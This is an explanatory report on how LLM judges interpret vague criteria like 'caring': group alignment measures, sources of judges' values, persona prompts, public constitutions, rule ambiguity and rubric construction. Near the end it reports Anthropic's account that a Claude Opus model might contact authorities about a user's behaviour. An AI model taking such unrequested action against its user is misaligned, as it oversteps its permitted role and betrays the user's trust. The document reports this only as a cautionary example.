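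## Whose values fill the gap

If a judge asked to choose the more caring of two replies rewards sympathy more than practical advice, it will match some people's idea of caring better than others'. To find out whose, a researcher can have people from several groups judge the same pairs under the same instruction, then compare their choices with the judge's.

### Comparing a judge with groups of people

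Suppose nurses and engineers judge 1,000 pairs, and the majority of each group picks the same reply in 850 of them. The caring judge picks that reply 720 times. In the other 150 pairs, it sides with the nurses 100 times and with the engineers 50 times. Its overall agreement is 82% with the nurses and 77% with the engineers, only a small gap, even though it sides with the nurses twice as often when the groups differ. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, avoid this problem by counting only questions on which two groups' majority answers differ. Their agreement score is the share of matches that go to the first group. Here it is 100/150, or 0.67, and 0.5 would mean that the judge favours neither group.

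A majority can also hide disagreement within a group. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compares the whole spread of answers instead:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{D(M_q, G_q)}{D_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $M_q$ is the model's distribution over the possible answers to question $q$, and $G_q$ is the group's. $D$ is a distance between the two distributions and $D_{\max}$ is the largest it can be, so alignment runs from 0 to 1. For a choice between two replies, the distance can be the difference between how often the model chooses one of them and the share of the group that chooses it. If the judge chooses reply A 90% of the time and 70% of nurses choose it, alignment on that pair is 0.8.

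Comparing average ratings would hide differences in how the ratings are spread. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. The two groups had the same average, but the men all chose the second or third of five levels, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive.

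An alignment figure means little without a measure of how well people agree with each other. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, the judges agreed with the people 88% as well as the people agreed among themselves. On two more subjective rubrics, the figures were 58% and 66%.

Nurses and a judge could also choose the same replies for different reasons, so it helps to fit weights to each group's choices using the same attribute readings, then correlate them with the judge's weights. The result applies only to that judge, since Cao and colleagues found that weights differ considerably between judges.

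Alignment scores can also mislead when the judge is indecisive. A judge that splits evenly between the replies in every pair will have an alignment of 0.95 with a group that splits 55–45 and only 0.60 with a group that splits 90–10, whatever either group values. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found this pattern when they put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and averaged out the effect of option order. The models' answers were close to evenly spread, so the models seemed to represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers, regardless of their training data. These models are old, but it is still worth checking for the problem by counting how often the judge's most likely answer is also the group's most common one, which ignores the spread.

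### Which groups judges resemble

Elle applied the alignment measure to seven open reward models. The opinions came from PRISM and from OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from American opinion surveys with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle used a softmax function to turn each model's reward scores for the possible answers into a distribution. The choice of model affected alignment more than the choice of group did. Alignment with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across the reward models.

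However, the order of the groups was fairly consistent across models. When Elle ranked the OpinionQA groups by alignment with each model, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The best-aligned people were Southerners with less formal education. On two tests of stereotyping, BBQ and StereoSet, the models had no common pattern.

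Some of this may come from evenly spread answers. If a reward model scores the possible answers similarly, the softmax makes its distribution nearly flat, and a flat distribution closely matches the answers of a divided public. That could explain part of the range from 0.732 to 0.930, and why different models rank the same groups highly. The models are also dated, since Elle gathered most of the data in 2024.

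Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, studied how AI models interpret "reasonable", a word as vague as "caring". They asked 26 models for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, or the length of a police traffic stop. They also surveyed 500 people, asking about half for reasonable amounts and the rest for ideal ones. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but they varied less and were more favourable to governments and companies. They were closest to the answers of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. Some models also treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Patel and colleagues call these results suggestive and want more research to confirm them.

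Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open models as judges of how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were. They had 43,402 ratings from 971 people whose gender, age, race and education they knew. With no demographic information in the prompt, every instruction-tuned judge's ratings were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators, and closer to those of college-educated annotators than to those of annotators with less education. Whether the annotators were men or women made almost no difference.

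Elle's results on education are the opposite of those in the two later studies, and only Patel and colleagues found that models were closer to men. The studies used different models, questions and measures, any of which could explain the disagreement. A developer who wants to know whose idea of caring a judge applies can't look it up and will have to collect human choices on caring replies.

### Tracing a match to its source

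An AI judge asked to pick the more caring reply may choose much as nurses do without having learned its criteria from them. It may have learned from self-help writers who share nurses' priorities, or the judge and the nurses may both favor short replies. To identify a source of the judge's criteria, a researcher has to change that source and keep the others the same.

| Possible source | Keep the same | Change |
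|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Preference data, training method, prompt | The pretrained model |
| Human raters | Starting model, training method, questions | Whose answers the model learns from |
| Developers' written principles | Starting model, response pairs | The principles behind the labels |
| The prompt's author | Judge, response pairs | The instruction |

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Among ten leading reward models, those based on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom ("agency" in psychology), while those based on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships ("communion"). When one developer trained a Llama and a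 Gemma reward model on the same preference data, the Llama version's top answer was "Freedom" and the Gemma version's was "Love".

Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and stabilised about a third of the way through. Roughly 100,000 preference pairs were enough to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not the difference between either of them and a third family, Qwen. The experiment started from instruction-tuned models, so by itself it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the tuning that followed. The same difference already existed in the probabilities that the purely pretrained versions assigned to these words, which is better evidence for pretraining. A reward model's scores for single words also may not reliably predict its scores for whole replies.

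Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model measures the combined effect of everything that happened after pretraining. In Occhipinti and colleagues' 11 matched pairs, the average gap in alignment between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones, so instruction tuning can't be the original source of that gap. For age, however, base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators and most instruction-tuned models to the youngest. The tuned models received the prompts in a chat format and the base models received plain text, which may have contributed to these differences.

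*Value Drifts* (2025) finds that, within post-training, a model's values come mostly from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. Later training on widely used preference datasets hardly changed those values, because the preferred and rejected responses expressed similar values. Training on datasets written to widen the difference between the two did change them.

To isolate the effect of who the raters are, Liu and colleagues trained three small base models on survey answers from pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in eleven mixtures ranging from 0% to 100% of one group. On questions the training data covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance between the groups. When 70% of the answers came from one group, a model typically matched that group on more than 70% of the questions where it matched either. The exaggeration also appeared in the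 full answer distributions, so it wasn't just an effect of counting only the most likely answer. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions the data didn't cover, the models' preference shifted in the same direction but by less.

Early influences can also be hard to undo. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed an existing preference. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, left the preference almost intact when the data were balanced. To remove an extreme preference with this method, a clear majority of the answers had to come from the opposing group. Models trained on another model's output also acquired its preferences, even when that output contained no opinion questions. A judge's idea of caring could therefore have come from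 another company's model, whose raters and principles the judge's developers never saw.

Kundu and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of developers' principles. They trained two reward models on the same pairs, labelled under different principles for each model. A larger design would vary several sources together. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) combines two starting models, two preference datasets and two training algorithms in all eight possible ways, which lets researchers estimate the effect of each with the others held constant.

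### Asking the judge to answer for someone else

A developer can also try to get a particular group's reading of "caring" by naming the group in the prompt, for example by telling the judge to rate a comment as a Black woman would. Elle tried three such prompts on reward models and found very small effects. Most models matched the named group better without the prompt.

Occhipinti and colleagues compared each judge's ratings, with and without the profile, to real ratings from the group the profile named. Among base models, the profile improved the match in 10 of 11 cases. It improved the match for five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, worsened it for five and left two unchanged. The average effect on tuned models was close to zero because gains for some groups cancelled losses for others. Profiles improved the match with White annotators and men, and worsened it with women and with Asian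 and Black annotators. The largest loss for a single attribute was 0.033, for Black annotators. The split doesn't follow social disadvantage exactly, since profiles also improved the match with high-school-educated annotators and worsened it with those who had graduate degrees.

The losses were worst for offensiveness, where a profile naming a Black woman lowered alignment by 0.087. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the overall average, but the profile raised the tuned judges' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. The judges seem to have treated these groups as more easily offended. For politeness, profiles often improved alignment, but mainly because the judges had been rating emails too low and almost any profile raised their ratings.

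With about six ratings per text, each group's distribution on a single text is a rough estimate. The averages over thousands of texts are more reliable, and they give developers good reason not to substitute a demographic prompt for asking members of the group.

### Conventions that raters never wrote down

Asking people for ratings and giving the judge their written criteria may still not make it rate as they do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared human ratings with those of three language models and Jev, a judge that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On six of the seven, all four judges gave lower ratings than people did.

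Trained raters had scored English learners' essays on a five-level scale. For grammar, the description of level 3 was "Some errors in grammar and usage". The AI judges read the same description but rated the essays one to two levels lower on average. Their ratings matched the human label at most 19% of the time, whereas the two human raters matched each other 50% of the time. The raters had probably learned how many errors to expect from a teenager learning English, but the description doesn't include this.

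In another case, two collections of chatbot replies had the same description of an "engaging" reply. On a three-level scale, the judges scored one collection 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the raters, and the other at most 0.31 below. The raters may have graded each reply against the others in its collection. In the oddest example, 18 replies were supposed to make good use of a given fact, but the prompt contained none. The raters passed all 18, and Jev failed 16.

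The researchers inferred these conventions from the judges' mistakes, and they call the account exploratory. The judges might all tend to avoid giving top marks, or they might have learned the same habits from similar training data. For most of the datasets, the raters' instructions, which the judges didn't see, may have stated the convention. The account also doesn't explain the results of Perplexity's Decider, a second judge of Jev's type. It was given the same essay descriptions with no examples, and one version matched the human labels 51.0% of the time, almost as often as the raters matched each other.

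The paper suggests giving the same text to untrained people. If they also rate the essays too low, the text is missing something the trained raters knew. If they match the trained raters, the problem is more likely to be the judges. The same test would work for "caring". Volunteers on a crisis line might all avoid promising that things will get better, but never think to write that down as a criterion.

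### Asking the public for principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, the participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. Most statements had broad support, although software identified two separate opinion groups. Anthropic turned the results into 75 principles for training a model.

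About half the concepts and values in the public's list overlapped with the 58 principles Anthropic had written. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and tended to describe good behaviour more than bad. Anthropic thought most of the public's principles were original, though one closely follows Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics.

Some of the principles are specific, such as asking for clarification when a question is unclear. Others are hardly criteria, such as the earlier example about "the most good qualities" and one that asks for the "most worthwhile" response. The participants chose those words, but how they were applied depended on the model that compared the responses. Two people could have voted for "worthwhile" with opposite replies in mind. Comparing such a principle with the control directive would show whether the vote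 made any measurable difference.

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) tried to keep more of what people meant by using their stated reasons. Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, extends Inverse Constitutional AI, which has to infer why a response won. In one example, an annotator compared two replies to the nonsense message "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and found the losing one snarky because it asked the user to rephrase the message in English. The winning reply was also longer, so a model that didn't have the annotator's reason might infer that the annotator wanted detail.

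The method draws on annotators' reasons for individual choices and on PRISM participants' general statements about how AI should behave. A language model rewrites both as principles, and an algorithm groups similar ones. The grouping of general statements is designed to keep minority views represented. The model then summarises the most central principles in each group. For the final constitution, the method selects five principles drawn from reasons, based on how well they predict the annotators' choices, and five drawn from general statements, based on how closely the statements in their group agree.

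Of 51 people who compared this constitution with one from Inverse Constitutional AI, 41 preferred this one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated principles one at a time, without seeing the full lists. They had no significant preference for either set, though they rated the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI as somewhat fairer.

The new constitution also contained five principles from a different source, so the survey doesn't show that the reasons helped. All 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, and those subjects were much more common in the PRISM statements than in the annotators' reasons. Fairness, for example, appeared in 11.5% of the statements and 0.7% of the reasons. Adding the same general principles to the older constitution would be a better test. Bell and colleagues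 describe the results as candidate constitutions, which the people affected should discuss and ratify before a developer uses them.

### Whose reading should count

Measurements can show whose reading of "caring" a judge applies, but someone still has to decide whose it should apply. The instruction's author is an obvious choice. A hospital that asks for caring replies is responsible for them, and its staff can label a few hundred pairs of replies to show what they mean. The main objection is that patients are affected by a definition they had no part in. For example, a hospital worried about lawsuits might decide that the caring reply is the one that always refers people elsewhere.

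Patients could label the pairs instead. The woman whose brother won't answer her calls is better placed than a manager to say whether a reply helped her. But people's immediate preferences can work against them. In OpenAI's ARGO study, for example, the rubric for general users favoured accepting the user's premise. A judge that followed the woman's preferences might learn to give higher scores to replies that blame the quarrel entirely on her brother.

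A public process is most justified when a judge's verdicts will train a model that millions of people use, because the verdicts then affect far more than one organisation's users. Having people vote on example pairs as well as principles would leave less for the judge to interpret. Even so, a majority would decide for everyone what counts as caring, including for people with different customs around grief or family duty.

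Keeping several readings avoids that. A developer can collect labels from each group, fit a separate set of weights to each, and report that reply A wins under the nurses' reading and B under the engineers'. This suits benchmarks, which can publish more than one ranking. Training is harder because each response usually needs a single reward, so someone has to decide how to combine the readings. Pooling everyone's labels isn't neutral either, since Liu and colleagues' models tended to exaggerate whichever view was more common in the mixture. A chatbot could instead ask the woman whether she wants comfort or a plan, but that works only for differences the developer already knows about.

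## Writing the recovered criteria into the instruction

A developer who has recovered the caring judge's rubric can keep the instruction "choose the more caring reply" and use the rubric as a description of what the judge rewards. They can also add a line to correct something the judge gets wrong, such as "ignore length", or replace the word "caring" with a list of criteria. To check any of these choices, the developer can rerun the judge with the resulting instruction and compare its verdicts and weights with those from the vague instruction.

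### Rerunning the judge

As in the earlier comparison of paraphrases, the developer runs the judge on new pairs with both instructions, counts the verdicts that differ, subtracts the test-retest disagreement, and refits the weights.

If the developer wants to accept the rubric, the written version should produce nearly the same verdicts and weights as "more caring" did. If it doesn't, the rubric may lack a criterion, or naming the criteria may have changed how the judge applies them. The logistic formula, with the recovered weights, helps to tell which happened. If it predicts the old verdicts well but the judge doesn't reproduce them with the written rubric, the wording is the more likely cause.

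A correction should change only one weight. Suppose "ignore length" lowers the weight on length from 0.3 to 0.1 but raises the weight on hedging from 0.4 to 0.8. The developer has reduced one unwanted preference but strengthened another. The comparison of rubric prompting with reweighting showed that naming a criterion doesn't set its weight, so a developer who needs exact weights should have a program apply them.

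After the criteria are written into the instruction, the verdicts should match the author's own labels more often and vary less between reruns and between judge models. They don't need to agree with the old verdicts, since someone who spells out the criteria usually wants the verdicts to change.

### Measuring disagreement about a rule

Written rules can leave a lot to interpretation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and rephrased each as a rule for a single response, such as "Your response must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Five open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters then judged whether responses from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, complied with the rules. The researchers tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations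 and the five most disputed rules on 5,000.

They measured disagreement by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of readers who give the answer $y$. If ten readers split 5–5, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. If they split 9–1, it is

$$-(0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47$$

A single dissenter therefore raises the measure to almost half its maximum. An average of 0.47 could mean one dissenter on every response, or an even split on about half the responses and unanimity on the rest, so it helps to report the share of unanimous responses too.

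For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented on more than half the responses. This happened on 86% of responses for the rule about humanity's benefit and 94% for one requiring the response to recognise a right to equality. The "best for humanity" experiment might well have produced different labels with a different feedback model. Some of the disputes were probably about whether a rule applied at all, because the models had to answer yes or no even for a response like a bread recipe, which expresses no desire to benefit humanity.

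He and colleagues first tried keeping the rules unchanged and telling the models how to interpret them. They adapted twelve strategies from the principles that American judges use to interpret statutes. For example, the narrow strategy tells the model to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, the broad one tells it to consider the rule's purpose, and "negative implication" tells it to assume that anything missing from a list was left out deliberately. The table shows the average entropy for the five most disputed rules.

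| The response must... | No strategy | Best strategy | Worst strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (give every word a meaning) | 0.71 |
| prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 |
| make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad) | 0.55 |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (make all parts compatible) | 0.57 |

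Entropy fell in 55 of the 60 combinations of rule and strategy, but no strategy was best for every rule. Negative implication helped most with equality and human control but was the worst choice for assumptions about the user. Some of the improvement may have come from a warning, included only in the prompts with a strategy, that many rules contain ambiguities a judge must resolve.

### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

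He and colleagues also tried changing the rules. For this they replaced the five-model panel with one model, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each response twelve times, once with each strategy. A smaller model rewrote the rules. In one version, it saw three disputed responses and proposed ten rewrites, and the program kept the one with the lowest entropy. This continued until the improvement fell below 0.01. In the other version, reinforcement learning trained the smaller model to maximise

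$$r = 0.8\,(1-\bar{H}) + 0.2\,(1-e)$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy and $e$ measures, from 0 to 1, how many characters changed. Here are three of the five rules, with their entropy on 5,000 new conversations:

| Original rule | Entropy | Revised rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
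| Respect everyone's privacy, property rights and so on | 0.345 | Do not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |

With twelve readings, one dissent on every response gives an entropy of 0.414. The rule about threats to humanity therefore went from roughly one dissent on every response to the equivalent of one dissent on 8% of responses.

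The rule about torture suggests how a rewrite can increase agreement by requiring less. The original requires the response to oppose torture, which a bread recipe doesn't do. The recipe does satisfy the revision, which only forbids approving of torture. A rule that every response satisfies has an entropy of zero, but it can't help a judge choose between two responses.

Seven people checked whether the rewritten rules had kept their original meaning. A majority thought so for most of the rules produced by reinforcement learning, but for only one out of five from the other version. The rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity had become a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Counting changed characters gives limited protection against such shifts, since deleting "not" changes only three letters.

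None of the five rewritten rules was among the five that had most divided the panel. The equality rule divided the panel most, yet the entropy never rose above 0.03 when Qwen2.5-32B applied it with different strategies. Twelve readings by one model are evidently a poor substitute for readings by several models. The experiment does not show whether the rewrites would make different models agree.

### Agreement on the wrong reading

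If ten judges all took "caring" to mean referring the person to a professional, the entropy of their judgements would be zero, but the hospital that wrote the instruction might still think they were wrong. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgements needn't match what the rule's author intended. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that disagreement between models can reflect several defensible moral positions, and that unanimity may be more troubling because it hides the choice the models have made between those positions.

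Using more models can't show what the author meant, so the hospital's staff need to label some pairs themselves, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include pairs on which the vague instruction and the one with written criteria produce different winners.

People can also show which criteria are still unclear. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) asked American adults whether 20 university speech policies permitted or prohibited what happened in 20 real campus controversies. Thirty people, split evenly between Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged each policy. If $x$ is their average answer on one case, from 0 for prohibited to 1 for permitted, their disagreement on that case is $4x(1-x)$. An even split scores 1 and a 9–1 split scores 0.36. A policy's ambiguity is its average disagreement over all the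 cases.

When language models took the place of human readers, using cases that another model had invented, their ranking of the policies had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, which is too low for simulated readers to replace people. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked even worse. A developer should therefore have people apply the criteria to real pairs, not just ask whether the wording seems clear.

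### Splitting broad criteria

"Shows empathy" is of little use as a criterion if nearly every reply satisfies it. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, present a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition that splits such criteria into narrower ones:

1. A model reads the question and eight sample responses, then proposes criteria.
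2. If more than two of the eight responses satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into more specific ones.
3. A filter removes any criterion that favours a response from the small model Llama 3 8B over one from GPT-4o, on the assumption that GPT-4o's response is better.
4. Another filter removes criteria that overlap with existing ones.
5. The process repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

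On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. Related criteria can still survive the filters, so the method gives them lower weights:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

$\Sigma$ describes how the criteria vary together across responses, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Suppose a rubric contains warm tone, sympathetic wording and concrete steps. All three vary equally, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and neither is correlated with steps. With equal weights, the two warmth criteria would make up 67% of the total. The formula gives them about 0.75 each and steps 1, which reduces their share to 60%. Two nearly identical criteria would still get about 0.71 each, or 1.4 together, which is more than a single criterion would get, so removing duplicates still matters.

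The table shows the judges' accuracy on 350 JudgeBench pairs, in per cent.

| Rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8 | 56.0 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 61.1 |
| Split and filtered, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 64.8 |

GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 17.7 points in total, but 11.2 of those came from seeing sample responses, before any splitting. With the full method, GPT-4o reached 72.4% using only Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses and 62.3% using only its own. JudgeBench questions have correct answers, so a rubric written from a stronger model's responses may partly reveal the answer. That can't explain all of the improvement, because GPT-4o also rose from 67.1% to 73.7% on human choices from Chatbot Arena.

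The finished rubrics were also useful for training. Shen and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B with different rewards and tested it on BiGGen Bench, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. Its score rose from 77.9% to 78.5% when the reward came from a judge's direct preferences, and to 82.8% when it came from the split and weighted rubrics.

For a word like "caring", the filter in step 3 needs replacing. Shen and colleagues warn that people may prefer caution or brevity on questions of value, even when a weaker model shows more of either, and recommend turning the filter off in such cases. The hospital could instead drop criteria that conflict with its staff's labels. The adjusted weights also don't describe the judge's priorities for "caring", since the formula uses only the relationships between criteria, not the judge's verdicts.

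### Choosing which criteria to keep

Language models can produce hundreds of plausible criteria, but choosing a good short list is harder. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, tested this on four legal and business review tasks, such as writing a memo about a vendor from its contracts and internal emails. Experts had written 58 to 73 criteria for each task. The researchers' system searched the documents in several ways, for example by contract clause or by following a company's name across documents, and produced 336 to 478 candidates per task.

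On average, the pool of candidates covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. When the system had to choose 60 candidates without access to the experts' list, coverage fell to 34.9%. A selection program with access to the list found 60 that covered the full 87.6%, so most of the criteria missing from the system's selection were already in the pool. Adding a new way of searching the documents increased coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more candidates with the existing searches added at most 1.5.

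The system ranked each candidate by how similar it was to its five nearest neighbours in the pool. This favours requirements that the models repeated many times, so the top 60 can contain the same point in several wordings, and a rare but important requirement ranks near the bottom. Karkehabadi and colleagues suggest judging candidates by what each adds to those already chosen. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used only four test tasks, and the model that generated the criteria also decided which ones matched the experts'.

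Someone recovering a judge's rubric has an advantage over this system because they can use the judge's verdicts to test which criteria are useful. They can add one criterion at a time and keep it only if it improves predictions of the verdicts on new pairs. A developer who wants to correct the judge can do the same with the author's labels in place of the verdicts.

### Retesting after an edit

*When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) reports that natural-looking rubric edits can pass standard validation and still reduce a judge's accuracy in a target domain by up to 27.9%. The judge therefore needs retesting in the domain where people will use it after every edit, even one that looks harmless.

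For the hospital, that means a fixed set of pairs based on its own patients' messages and labeled by its staff. General advice questions aren't enough. The developer should report the results for bereaved patients separately from those for people asking about appointments.

### What to leave vague

Suppose a woman writes that her father collapsed while they were arguing. One reply describes how frightened and guilty she must feel, and the other tells her to call an ambulance. A rubric that gives most weight to naming feelings would favour the first reply, which nobody who wrote the rubric would want. A judge asked for the more caring reply would be more likely to choose the one that mentions the ambulance. This is consistent with Anthropic's report that broad principles generalised better than long, specific ones.

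The law also uses vague standards for unforeseen cases. He and colleagues accept this, but point out that courts can review how officials apply a standard, while AI training has few comparable safeguards. *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues' own summary of the research, gives a possible example of what can go wrong. Anthropic had reported that a Claude Opus model might try to contact the authorities about a user's "egregiously immoral" behaviour. Nadeem and colleagues suggest that a principle favouring responses "less risky for humanity in the long run" could have led to this, though He and colleagues concede in the research paper that a causal link is hard to establish.

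Vagueness also may not help people with different views support the same text. Dong and colleagues found no reliable sign in public consultations in Taiwan and Austria that more ambiguous proposals won support from both sides. In a British experiment on political topics, more ambiguous group statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and won over few opponents. Simulated readers scored the ambiguity, so the evidence is limited, but it gives the hospital little reason to keep "caring" vague just to satisfy both nurses and managers.

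A vague instruction is easiest to justify when a person reviews the difficult verdicts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that applies several paraphrases of the same policy and sends a case to people when the answers differ. A hospital could do the same with its criteria for caring. If the paraphrases led to different verdicts on 10% of pairs, its staff would have to read 100 of every 1,000. That is manageable for a benchmark, but for a training set of 180,000 comparisons they would have to read 18,000. They could instead review a sample and use their decisions as examples for the judge to compare new cases with.

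The written instruction can also combine both approaches by listing the criteria the hospital is sure about, putting urgent danger first, and asking for the more caring reply when the list doesn't settle the choice. The judge should record each pair on which it uses that last clause. If it uses the clause often, many of the verdicts still depend on the implicit rubric, and the researcher needs to recover that rubric again on those pairs.
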